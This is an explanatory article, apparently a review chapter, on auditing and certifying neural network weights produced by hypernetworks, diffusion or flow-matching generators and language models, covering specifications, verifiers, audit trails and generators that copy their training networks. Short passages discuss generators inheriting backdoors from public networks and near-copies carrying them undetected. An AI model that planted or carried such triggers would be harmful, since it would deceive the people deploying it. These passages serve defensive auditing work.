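# Auditable generation of neural network weights: guarantees, checks and records

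## Weight generators and what it would mean to certify their output

A weight generator outputs the weights of another neural network, usually from a description of the task that network should perform. Weights normally come from training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts them over many steps until the network does well on example data. A generator skips that procedure for each new network. Certifying its output means giving evidence that the generated network meets a stated requirement, in a form that someone who distrusts the generator can check.

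### Weights, ReLU units and adapters

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The entries of W and b across all layers are the network's weights, written together as θ. For a given architecture (the number and shape of the layers), θ determines everything the network computes.

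Most of the networks that verifiers study use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their nonlinear function. It is defined as relu(z) = max(0, z), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) shows that these units can express exact rules, using a construction with two of them. For a whole-number input f and a whole-number threshold k, the expression relu(f − k + 1) − relu(f − k) equals 1 when f ≥ k and 0 otherwise. With k = 3, an input of 2 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 3 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 7 gives 5 − 4 = 1. One more unit in the next layer can combine m such tests g₁, …, gₘ into an "and", because relu(g₁ + … + gₘ − (m − 1)) equals 1 when every test is 1 and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows the rule can therefore write down the weights without data.

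Training does not need to know the rule. Gradient descent, the standard method, measures the network's error on examples, works out for each weight which small change would reduce that error, moves all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats. A weight generator replaces this loop with a single map,

θ = h(c),

where c is the task descriptor and h is the generator. In Tian, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Weight*, c is a list of phrases such as "a photo of a cat", and θ consists of two matrices, 512 × 16 and 16 × 512, which turn the features from a frozen image network into a classifier for the listed classes. That makes 16,384 generated numbers. Many generators also draw random noise z, so that θ = h(c, z) and the descriptor settles only a probability distribution over weights.

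For large models the output is usually an adapter. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original matrix W frozen and adds a change ΔW = BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. Take B as the column (1, 2, 0) and A as the row (3, 0, −1). Their product is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

so six numbers specify nine. The saving grows with size: for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension (the rank) of 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers against 16.8 million. Doubling B and halving A gives the same ΔW, and reordering the hidden units of an ordinary network likewise leaves its function unchanged. Since many different weight files describe one function, a requirement on behaviour has to concern the function.

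### Three families of generator

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides weight generators into hypernetworks and generative models, and includes language models that output weights among the generative models. General-purpose language models should be a separate family, because they now write weights without being trained to do so.

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, called the target network. During training, the target network runs on task data with the weights it has just received, and the resulting error is backpropagated to the hypernetwork, so training doesn't require examples of "correct" weights.

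A generative model of weights learns how weights are distributed across a collection of trained networks, then samples new weights from that distribution. Many of these models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until usable weights remain.

Language models write weights as text, or write a short program that sets them. *NeuroGen* (2025) first trains a language model on saved networks so that it can output parameters from a description. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "weight-space programming" for cases where a general-purpose model reads and writes weights directly, without gradient descent.

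### The case for generating weights

*Position* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026), a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes the fullest argument for generating weights. It notes that generative AI produces images, sound and text on demand, while the models that produce them still come from repeated, compute-intensive optimisation. It argues that trained weights have structure and should be modelled and sampled like other structured data. Saved networks should therefore count as "a first-class data modality", and making a model should become conditional sampling from p(W | A, C, R), where W is the weights or weight update, A the architecture, C the task or user, and R the training recipe. Developers would then ask "What distribution of models should we sample from?" instead of how to fine-tune a model.

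Wang and colleagues think this is feasible because of findings from research on optimisation. Paths of low error often connect separately trained networks, many apparently different solutions are the same network with its units reordered, and training seems to explore only a few of the directions open to it. They concede that a path between two good networks gives no method for finding a robust or safe one. They describe adapter generation as the most mature regime and generated complete networks of roughly 10 to 200 million parameters as increasingly competitive. Generating weights for unseen architectures and sampling a complete frontier model remain open problems. Most results so far match well-tuned optimisation without beating it.

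They argue that weight generation can matter even if it doesn't outperform gradient descent at training entire foundation models, because it can replace the small updates that developers repeatedly make for adaptation and personalisation. This seems right, but it also makes certification difficult, because small updates don't get a formal review.

Conventional review assumes that new models arrive rarely. A developer trains the model, testers measure it, a red team attacks it to find failures, and somebody signs it off. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that each resulting report covers one specific set of weights, so the certification no longer holds if the weights change. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) observes that repeating the whole process is often impractical, because it takes too much computation or time, or because the reviewer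 cannot obtain the training data. A generator that takes five seconds per adapter could produce 17,280 in a day. Wang and colleagues describe HY-WU, a system that makes a new adapter for each input. Its 8.11-billion-parameter generator supplies 0.72 billion adapter parameters to an 80-billion-parameter model during use. A person has no time to review each adapter in such a system, so either a program must check each one as it is generated, or the assurance must cover the generator's possible outputs in advance.

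The position paper recognises a supply-chain problem. A generator trained on public networks may reproduce proprietary weights or inherit backdoors, planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The paper recommends including provenance tracking, watermarking, privacy audits and safety screening in the release process. Those measures would help, but none of them establishes that a given generated network does what someone asked for. Han and colleagues identify this gap, writing that current pipelines often produce weights "without explicit guarantees on their intended functionality".

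### Which networks does the guarantee cover?

A specification is a requirement written precisely enough that a program can decide whether a network meets it. Write S(θ) for "the network with weights θ meets the specification". Three quite different claims then go by the name of a guarantee:

- **Single network:** S(h(c)) holds for the one descriptor c that produced this network.
- **Every output:** S(h(c)) holds for every descriptor c in a permitted set, and for every random draw if the generator uses noise.
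- **Most outputs:** when descriptors come from a stated distribution, S(h(c)) holds with probability at least 1 − ε.

Gross makes the single-network claim. A language model writes a policy, a network that chooses actions. A model checker then uses the finished weights and a formal model of the environment to compute the probability that the policy meets a requirement. The result applies only to that network and that requirement. Six networks completed two jobs in a simulated taxi task with probability 1. When the checker tested them again with a third job added, two of them completed it with probability 0.

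Showing that every output of a generator has a property requires reasoning about sets of weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a region around a trained network in which all weight values satisfy a performance requirement, and move any proposed update that falls outside the region back into it. A generator that ended with this step could output only weights from the region. Another approach is to choose a type of layer that has the property whatever its parameters are. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves monotonicity this way for every parameter setting that a model can reach in training, and contrasts this with verification after the fact, which handles "one parameter setting at a time".

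*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows how much harder verification becomes when it must cover a set of weights rather than one fixed network. For a fixed ReLU network, deciding whether the outputs stay within stated limits for all inputs in a stated range is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm does it in polynomial time on every instance unless P = NP. The problem stays within linear arithmetic because the unknown inputs are multiplied only by constants. When the weights are unknown too, each layer multiplies one unknown by another, and verification becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks with no nonlinear units, for which the fixed-weight problem is easy. These worst-case results explain why practical methods use simple, conservative regions of weights.

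Even if the most-outputs claim holds with ε = 1%, a generator that produces one network every five seconds could produce about 173 failures a day on average, with nothing to identify them. The bound also depends on users requesting the kinds of task in the stated distribution. Many generators are designed for a weaker goal. Tian and colleagues' formal goal, for example, is for the generated networks' average performance to exceed a threshold, but an average accuracy of 90% is compatible with nine perfect networks and one that is always wrong.

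A guarantee must also state which inputs it covers. Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations*, build a hypernetwork that turns a dataset into a predictor, and they compute a separate guarantee for each predictor. This guarantee is a risk certificate, a statistical bound on a single network's error rate on further data from the same source, which holds with a stated probability. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cover every weight setting in their region, but they bound average performance over a data distribution, estimated from a finite sample. Neither result rules out a bad answer on a particular input. That requires a proof over all permitted inputs, because testing shows only what happened on the inputs tried.

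### Certificates, checkers and audit trails

In the system that Gross built, the language model returns the weights with notes on what the neurons compute and 5 to 20 sample situations, each paired with the intended action. Software runs the network on those situations and sends any mismatches back for correction. This catches arithmetic errors and transposed matrices, but because the language model chose both the situations and the intended actions, a network that correctly implements a mistaken plan will pass. The model checker works from the environment's rules and the actions the network actually selects, without using the notes or the intended actions.

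A certificate is evidence for a stated property that someone who does not trust the generator can check. It has to identify the exact weights, the specification and any assumptions, and give that person something to run. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A language model wrote a network that computes the day of the week, but set one constant to 4 instead of 5, which put every date one day out. After correcting the constant, the researchers ran the network on every date in the stated domain, 1600 to 2399, which took 8 seconds. They also proved that rounding cannot alter the sums, so the run amounts to a proof that does not depend on the language model's confidence in its constant. Anyone with the weights can repeat the run.

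Most domains are too large to enumerate, so the evidence comes from a verifier, and its value depends on whether the verifier is sound and complete. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if it proves every true property, given enough time. Bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the layers, is sound but not complete. Suppose two units both carry the same value x, between 0 and 1, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but a method that tracks only the two ranges computes an interval from −1 to 1. That interval is correct, since it contains 0, but it is too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.5. Complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks, with the worst-case running time described above.

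Soundness is the most important property of a verifier used to issue certificates, because an unsound verifier can certify bad networks. Incompleteness is less serious. It means the verifier rejects some good networks, but a generator can produce another candidate with little compute. Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that verifiers that ignore floating-point rounding can give wrong results, since the deployed network does not compute with exact real numbers.

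An audit trail is a tamper-evident record of how a network was generated, checked and changed. It can show that the deployed file is the one the verifier examined. It also identifies the generator, so if one network has a fault, people can find the others that came from the same generator. Public practice falls far short of this. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, repositories hold millions of models, most of them undocumented, and nobody can reliably determine their capabilities and provenance.

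A tamper-evident trail shows that nobody altered an entry after it was recorded, but not that the entry was accurate or that nobody left out an inconvenient run. Bhattacharjee and colleagues logged a prediction before each of their experiments, but they say that the log has no external timestamp and is therefore "self-attested". They also report that some claims in their earlier laboratory notebook were wrong. Even a complete and honest history does not show that a network behaves correctly. To show that, the record has to contain a certificate or enough material for an outsider to rerun the check.

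## Writing the requirement so that it can be checked

People who need a certificate usually start with an intention, such as "the dose must be safe" or "the car must stay on the road". To turn that intention into a specification, they have to decide which inputs the specification covers, what counts as failure and how much failure is acceptable. Those decisions also determine whether test results are enough or a proof is needed.

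### Descriptors and specifications

The task descriptor is the generator's input, and the specification is the test that the generated network has to pass. The two are easy to confuse, partly because some developers use one word for both. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls the generator's input a "specification". Its system takes a request such as "Classify if this email requires immediate attention" and outputs an adapter that makes a small language model do the job. No program can decide from that request alone whether the adapter is good enough, because the request does not define which emails are urgent or how many mistakes the user will tolerate.

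A specification needs to be written more carefully than a descriptor. When Zhang and colleagues added heavy typing errors, ambiguity and formatting faults to their descriptors all at once, accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. The same faults would make a specification useless, because a checker evaluates it literally.

One descriptor can also fit several specifications. Text2Weight's captions name 8 to 32 classes, which Tian and colleagues merge into a vector of 512 numbers. Someone sorting a photo album and someone running a wildlife survey could submit the same list of animals, but the person running the survey might need a network that almost never misses a lynx.

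### Average performance

Tian and colleagues' formal goal for a descriptor c is

E[M(f_θ, c)] ≥ τ, with θ drawn from p(θ | c),

where f_θ is the generated network, M is a performance measure such as accuracy, and τ is a threshold. The average runs over the networks that the generator might draw for c. Suppose τ is 80% and five draws give accuracies of 96%, 96%, 96%, 96% and 16%. Their average is exactly 80%, so the generator meets the goal. With eight classes, random guessing scores 12.5%, so the user who receives the fifth network has something barely better than guessing.

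If the networks' average accuracy is at least τ, up to (1 − τ)/(1 − a) of them can still have accuracy a or lower. For τ = 80% and a = 50%, that is 40% of the networks.

For unseen tasks, Tian and colleagues also average over descriptors, so a generator can meet the goal while always failing on one kind of task. Sampling another network would not help a user who asks for that kind of task. Accuracy is itself an average over images, so a classifier for 20 equally common classes can reach 95% while misclassifying every image of one class.

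This happens in practice. Zhang and colleagues' generator gave exactly the reference answer in 73.78% of test cases. In *Compile by Training*, Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026) collected descriptors from the same benchmark for which the generator had produced no exact match. Some of its answers for these descriptors were acceptable but worded differently from the reference, but a language model acting as judge accepted only 22.4% of the answers.

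Averages are useful for comparing generators. To protect individual users, the specification should apply the threshold to each network, for example by requiring P(M(f_θ, c) ≥ a) ≥ 1 − ε for every permitted c.

### Bounds over a region, and robustness

Most verifiers work with requirements of the form

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y,

where X is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe one of its properties: if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

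A much smaller network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h1 = relu(x1 − x2)
h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 + h2.

The requirement is y ≤ 1.6 for all permitted inputs. For example, when x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.3, h1 is 0.6, h2 is 0.2 and y is 0.8, which meets the requirement. The proof for all permitted inputs comes later.

Robustness is a requirement on the region around one chosen input x̂:

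if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

In the running example, y = 0.3 at x̂ = (0.5, 0.2). If each input moves by up to 0.05, x1 − x2 stays between 0.2 and 0.4 and x1 + x2 − 1 stays negative, so y stays between 0.2 and 0.4. The network is robust here for δ = 0.1 but not for δ = 0.05.

Robustness requires only that the answer stay stable, so a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout the region passes. The choice of x̂ matters too. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, nobody has a precise definition of the inputs a network will meet in use, so people usually draw small regions around its training examples. A network generated from a sentence has no training examples of its own, so someone has to supply the reference points.

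### Relations between several runs

Some requirements relate a network's outputs for different inputs. Suppose y must never fall when x2 rises and x1 stays the same. The running example gives y = 0.5 at (0.5, 0) and y = 0 at (0.5, 0.5), which breaks the requirement, although neither output is wrong in itself. A requirement on how several runs of a network relate to each other is called a hyperproperty. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, use hyperproperties to write global specifications, which cover the whole input space instead of small regions around known points.

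These are easy to get wrong. An obvious version of global robustness would require any two nearby inputs to receive the same class. But a chain of small steps connects any input to any other, so the only networks that pass give every input the same class. Boetius and Leue instead limit how far the output scores may change, or add an extra class with which the network can mark an input as non-robust. Another option is Lipschitz continuity,

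‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

which bounds the change in output by a multiple L of the change in input.

Their formula for monotonicity is meant to require that an output does not increase when input i increases, but it omits the condition that the other inputs stay the same. If two input vectors have the same value for input i but differ elsewhere, the formula applies to them in both orders, so neither output may exceed the other and the two must be equal. The formula therefore allows the output to depend only on input i, and a verifier that applied it as written would reject nearly every useful network.

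Checking a hyperproperty requires two or more copies of the network in one query. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the common query language for verifiers, allows only one network, so people first merged the copies into a larger model, which meant that the verified file was not the deployed file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lets a query declare several networks and state that two are equal, so a verifier can reuse what it has computed for one copy. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes another workaround, which moves part of the specification into a new network.

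### Behaviour over time

For a network that chooses actions, the requirement often concerns a whole sequence of them. Gross gives this example for a robot:

P≥0.99(¬collision U goal).

The U stands for "until". A run satisfies the part in brackets if the robot reaches the goal and has not collided at any step before that. Such runs must have a total probability of at least 0.99.

The "until" requirement differs from P≤0.01(◊ collision), where ◊ means "eventually", which limits the probability that the robot ever collides to at most 0.01. A robot that never moves could meet that limit, whereas the "until" version also counts not reaching the goal as a failure. The "until" version doesn't cover collisions after the robot reaches the goal, so those would need a separate clause.

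A reward function doesn't replace such a bound. With a reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for colliding, a policy that arrives in 95% of runs and collides in 5% scores 0.90, while one that arrives in 85% and never collides scores 0.85. The policy that collides scores higher, and neither reaches 0.99.

The probability also depends on a model of the environment and a starting state. If the model understates how often the wheels slip, the checker will compute a probability that is correct for the model but not for the real environment. Changing the task also changes the model, which is why taxi policies that passed with two jobs could fail with three.

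### A brief for changing a language model

Suppose a company wants an adapter that updates its assistant because the refund deadline has moved from 14 to 30 days. A written brief might be:

- **Must change:** answers about the deadline give 30 days.
- **May change:** the wording of other answers about refunds.
- **Must not change:** everything else, including refusals to disclose customer data.

The last line can be written as "for every prompt x outside A, f₁(x) means the same as f₀(x)", where f₀ is the model before the change, f₁ is the model after it, and A is the set of prompts about refunds. This needs checking because the adapter alters matrices that process every prompt, including those outside A.

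Verifiers can already compare two networks when their outputs are numerical. Cordeiro and colleagues describe equivalence properties, which require two networks to give similar outputs for the same input, and VNN-LIB 2.0 has a declaration for two networks with the same structure and different weights. But the brief relies on the phrases "about refunds" and "means the same", which are not numerical ranges or inequalities. To turn the brief into a specification, its author must add a source of prompts, a rule for deciding which prompts belong to A, a judge and a permitted failure rate.

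The judge will make mistakes. The judge Deng and colleagues used agreed with their own labels in 97.7% of 128 cases. If a brief tolerates unwanted changes in at most 1% of answers, a judge with an error rate above 2% cannot show whether the requirement is met without some correction for its errors. Even with a perfect judge, the result is a rate measured on sampled prompts, not a proof.

### From doses and speeds to raw vectors

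A doctor thinks in degrees and kilograms, but a network usually receives rescaled numbers. If the training data had a mean temperature of 37.5 °C and a standard deviation of 0.8, the range from 36.5 to 40 °C becomes −1.25 to 3.125. With other training data, the same rescaled range would stand for different temperatures. Categories are also encoded as numbers, and Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. Verifiers often receive the whole interval from 0 to 1, including values such as 0.97 that match neither answer. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between meaningful quantities and vectors the embedding gap.

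In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query for the running example looks like this, without its version line:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.6))
```

The last line is the negation of the requirement because the verifier searches for an input that satisfies every line. A result of "unsatisfiable" therefore means that no input breaks the bound. If the writer forgets to reverse the inequality, the verifier checks a different property. Queries also get longer as the input grows. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the one-line robustness formula takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB 1.0 for a small image.

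The specification language Vehicle, which *Vehicle* (2024) presents as the first tool to bridge the embedding gap, keeps the requirement close to its mathematical form:

```
@network
f : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
bounded = forall x .
  (0 <= x ! 0 <= 1 and 0 <= x ! 1 <= 1) => f x ! 0 <= 1.6
```

Its compiler produces the verifier's queries, a penalty to use in training, and a statement for a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs). The author can include the rescaling in the specification.

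Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, did this for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The intention was that the concentration in the blood should never exceed a safe limit, C, however many doses the patient receives. They reduced it to a condition on a single dose:

c + κ·f(c) ≤ C,

where c is the current concentration, f(c) is the chosen dose, and κ is the peak rise in concentration per unit of dose. If doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, the condition keeps every later concentration below the limit as well. The specification gives temperature, weight and the other inputs in clinical units, and Vehicle applies the rescaling.

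The proof assumes a simplified model of the body, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. A controller that always gives a dose of zero would meet the safety condition, so a usable specification must also require effective treatment. In their listing, the rescaled and clinical vectors have the same type, a list of five real numbers, so the compiler would not report an error if someone confused them.

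### Who should write the specification

The people responsible for the whole system are best placed to say what it must do, but the condition on the network may be far from obvious. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, consider a car in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network f receives the latest reading s and the previous reading s′, and outputs a change in velocity. The requirement is

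|f(s, s′) + 2s − s′| < 1.25 whenever s and s′ lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

This is not obvious from "stay on the road", but it follows from the car's motion. If p and p′ are the latest and previous positions, the next position is 2p − p′ plus the shift in wind plus f(s, s′). When f is close to −2s + s′, the positions cancel, leaving at most 1 from the wind, 0.5 and 0.25 from the two sensor errors, and less than 1.25 from the network. The car therefore stays less than 3 units from the centre, its next reading is within 3.25, and the same argument applies at the next step.

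The proof about the car assumes nothing about the network except the inequality, so it covers any controller that satisfies it. If a generator produced a thousand controllers, we would only need to check the inequality for each one.

Language models can help draft specifications. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts individual requirements from a document, discards those that the system model cannot express, and translates the rest into formal queries. It worked well in three scenarios, but its developers leave recurring failures and errors that pass from one stage to the next for future work. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that specifications written by GPT-4o, a much older model, often failed verification. Those failures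 are visible, but a wrong specification that the network satisfies produces a valid certificate for the wrong property.

The risk is greatest when the specification comes from the same text as the network. Suppose the text is "mark invoices as late after 30 days", and a language model counts an invoice as late on day 30. If it uses that reading to write both the weights and the tests, every test will pass, even if the accountant meant day 31. Deng and colleagues' system is partly circular in this way. Language models act as teachers by turning a description into training examples, and a judge marks the results against the same description. GPT-5.5 is both one of the teachers and the judge. The researchers warn that training may pass on the teachers' errors, though they did compare the judge with their own labels.

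Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write their benchmark's tasks and reference answers. Human answers matched 92 of 100 references, so the references are mostly sound. The generator scored 73.78% on the benchmark but only 50.68% on 1,618 descriptions submitted by users. A much larger model, prompted directly, scored 68.70% and 51.85%. This suggests that the users' tasks were harder or less clear for any model, and that the synthetic benchmark was a poor guide to performance on them.

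The generator can know the specification. Gross gives the language model both the formal requirement and the model of the environment, and the checker then applies the same requirement to the finished weights. But the language model must not be able to change the requirement or replace it with its own reading of the task. If a language model drafts the specification, someone who knows the task should work out a few borderline cases by hand, such as the invoice on day 30, before seeing the draft.

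## Choosing a generator and knowing how it fails

Once an auditor has a specification, they need to know what generates the weights. The kind of generator determines which faults are likely and whether anyone can reproduce the network.

### Hypernetworks

A hypernetwork learns from the errors of the networks it generates. The smallest example has a target network with one weight, f(x) = θx, and a hypernetwork with one weight of its own, a, which outputs θ = a·c for descriptor c. Suppose the correct behaviour for descriptor c is to multiply by 2c, so that a should end up at 2. One training step, starting from a = 1 and using c = 3, goes like this:

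1. The hypernetwork outputs θ = 3.
2. The target network receives x = 1 and outputs 3. The correct answer is 6, so the squared error is 9.
3. The gradient of the error is −6 with respect to θ. Since θ changes by 3 for each unit of a, the gradient with respect to a is −18.
4. A step of size 0.01 moves a to 1.18, and θ for this descriptor becomes 3.54.

The step also changes the network for every other descriptor. For c = 5 the hypernetwork now outputs 5.9 instead of 5, which is closer to the correct value of 10, although training never used that descriptor. This sharing lets a hypernetwork handle new tasks, but it also means that further training voids any certificate for the c = 5 network.

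*Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models* (Zhou, 2026) uses a hypernetwork that outputs one weight at a time. Its input describes the weight's position, the architecture and the task. A layer with 784 inputs and 10 outputs therefore takes 7,840 queries, which the software runs in batches. The hypernetwork stays the same size however large the target network is. Each training step draws a task and an architecture at random.

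Zhou reports that this design is competitive with direct training on image, graph, text and formula-fitting tasks, whereas networks from earlier hypernetworks usually did worse than trained ones and needed further training before use. The generator can also generate another hypernetwork, with up to three of these between the original and the final network. With three, an auditor would have a chain of five networks, of which a developer trained only the first directly.

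Text-to-LoRA (2025) generates an adapter for a language model from a description of the task. In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate an adapter from a passage of text, so that the model can answer questions about the passage without rereading it. They criticise Text-to-LoRA and similar systems for reusing a small network to make the adapter in separate pieces, which leaves the pieces poorly coordinated.

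SHINE appends M trainable "memory" vectors to the passage and runs the language model over the result. It collects the model's internal values at the memory positions in every layer. A small transformer then mixes these values across layers and positions, and software cuts its output into the adapter's matrices. Liu and colleagues choose

M = ⌈rD/H⌉,

where r is the adapter's rank, D is the total of the input and output widths of the matrices in one layer, and H is the width of the model's internal vectors. This gives the memory at least as many numbers as the adapter. With r = 8, D = 50,000 and H = 4,000, for example, each layer needs 400,000 adapter numbers and M is 100. A model with 36 layers would receive 14.4 million numbers from a single pass.

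Liu and colleagues trained SHINE on 6 billion tokens (word pieces) of ordinary text and then on questions and answers. They report that it clearly outperformed earlier methods and was still improving with scale.

A hypernetwork normally uses no random noise, so an auditor with the same generator and descriptor can regenerate the network and compare it with the deployed file.

### Flow matching and diffusion

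Generative models of weights learn from finished networks. In Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026), in *DeepWeightFlow*, the training data for each generator is usually 100 networks, all trained separately from different random starting points. The method, called flow matching, treats each network as a long list of numbers, x₁, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a list of random noise, x₀, of the same length.
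2. Choose a time t between 0 and 1 and take the point xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, with a little extra noise.
3. Train the generator to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from xₜ and t.

For a single weight with x₀ = −1, x₁ = 3 and t = 0.25, the point is 0 and the correct prediction is 4. To make a new network, the generator starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions until t = 1.

When lines to different networks pass through the same point, the generator learns their average direction there. This causes trouble when many weight files compute the same function. The running example from the previous section has two hidden units, relu(x1 − x2) and relu(x1 + x2 − 1), and either can come first. Averaging the two orderings turns both units into relu(x1 − 0.5). The averaged network ignores x2, and at the input (0.5, 0) it outputs 0, while the original outputs 0.5. Text2Weight's classifiers have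 16 hidden units, which allow about 21 trillion orderings.

Gupta and colleagues deal with this by reordering the units of every training network to match one reference network as closely as possible. They found that this helped with very large networks but made little difference for moderately sized ones. Tian and colleagues instead penalise their generator whenever reordering its input does not reorder its output in the same way. They concede that existing generators often have difficulty meeting this condition.

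DeepWeightFlow can generate complete networks with about 100 million weights, and Gupta and colleagues report high accuracy without further training. DeepWeightFlow takes no task description, so developers generally train a separate generator for each task and architecture. Some of the networks contain running averages that developers must recompute from the original training data after generation. This changes how the network behaves, so the auditor has to examine the file afterward.

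Text2Weight uses diffusion. Tian and colleagues add noise to trained weights in many small steps and train a transformer to predict the noise from the noisy weights and the text. To generate weights, they start from pure noise and reverse the process. They used 36,000 pairs of text and weights, 12,000 from each of three image collections, and kept a fifth of the tasks for testing. The best version averaged 73.6% accuracy on these unseen tasks, against 64.0% for a single universal classifier. It scored 66.0% on CIFAR-100, 71.5% on TinyImageNet and 83.2% on Caltech-256. The paper's introduction reports above 80% for TinyImageNet, which does not match the results table.

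Accuracy on seen tasks was slightly lower, at 72.9%, probably because the "unseen" tasks are new combinations of familiar classes. A CIFAR-100 task has 20 of the 100 classes on average, so each class appears in roughly 1,900 of the 9,600 training tasks. The result is good evidence about new combinations of classes, but not about classes absent from the training tasks.

### Generators that copy their training networks

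High accuracy does not show that a generator has made anything new. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, tested whether four generators made new networks or only reproduced the ones they were trained on. They measured the straight-line distance from each generated network's weights to those of the nearest training network, and compared it with the distance from each training network to its own nearest neighbour.

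| Generator | What it generates | Training network to nearest other | Generated network to nearest training network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | classifiers for house-number digits | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| G.pt | classifiers for handwritten digits | 3.64 | 2.25 |
| HyperDiffusion | networks that encode 3D aeroplanes | 109.5 | 7.0 |
| P-diff | two layers of an image classifier | 0.3 | 5.4 |

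For every generator except P-diff, generated networks were closer to a training network than separately trained networks were to each other. Their outputs were also similar to those of their nearest training networks. The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Generative Modeling of Weights* shows that networks from Hyper-Representations gave the same answer as their nearest training network on 98.5% of test images, while neighbouring training networks agreed with each other on 75.6%. Zeng and colleagues also drew 20,000 networks from HyperDiffusion and matched each to its nearest training network. All but 129 of the 2,749 training networks were matched at least once.

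P-diff was trained on networks from 300 consecutive steps of a single training run, so those networks were almost identical. Its outputs were more accurate than networks made by adding random noise to the training networks, a method that worked as well as the other generators. However, Zeng and colleagues got similar accuracy and behaviour by averaging 16 of P-diff's training networks.

HyperDiffusion also copied networks with random weights, so its copying does not depend on useful structure in the weights. It has 1.4 billion parameters, while its training collection contains about 101 million numbers. Increasing G.pt's training collection from 2.1 million to 20.4 million saved networks removed the signs of copying, but an eightfold increase for Hyper-Representations did not.

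Gupta and colleagues respond to the study by training every network in their collection independently, which answers the criticism of P-diff. But independent training alone does not prevent copying, since the other three generators already used networks from separate runs and still produced near-copies. Their collection of 100 networks is also much smaller than the ones HyperDiffusion and Hyper-Representations copied from.

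Wang and colleagues are more optimistic because they think good networks occupy low-dimensional regions of weight space, which should make them easier to learn. The supplement's estimates are compatible with this but less encouraging. CIFAR-10 classifiers seem to vary in about 62 to 100 independent ways, depending on the estimation setting, compared with only 12 to 24 for the images they classify. Zeng and colleagues do not claim that this difference causes the copying.

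Copying is disappointing for anyone who wants new networks, but it can help with assurance. Whenever a generated network is wrong, either its neighbour is also wrong or the two disagree. So, on the same distribution of inputs,

error of the new network ≤ error of the old network + rate of disagreement.

If an old network has an error rate of 5% and the new one agrees with it on 98.5% of inputs, the new network's error rate is at most 6.5%. An auditor can measure agreement on unlabelled inputs. If the two rates are estimated from samples, both need a margin for sampling error.

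The same argument fails for a requirement that must hold on every input, because the new network may violate the requirement on an input where the two networks disagree. To reuse an existing proof for the new network, one must show that the new weights lie in a region the proof covers.

A near-copy can also inherit faults such as backdoors. If it agrees with an old, backdoored network almost everywhere, it probably contains the backdoor too, and ordinary accuracy tests would miss it in both. The auditor should therefore ask for the generator's training collection, align the units, find the nearest networks and look up their known faults. It would be sensible to fully examine any output that is far from every checked network. In the supplement, the HyperDiffusion output furthest from the training collection encoded a visibly degraded shape.

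### Language models that write weights

In experiments that Takehi and colleagues published on 2 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote networks to play MinAtar games, which are miniature versions of Atari games. It received a game's rules and source code and returned 20,486 numbers in one reply, without running any code.

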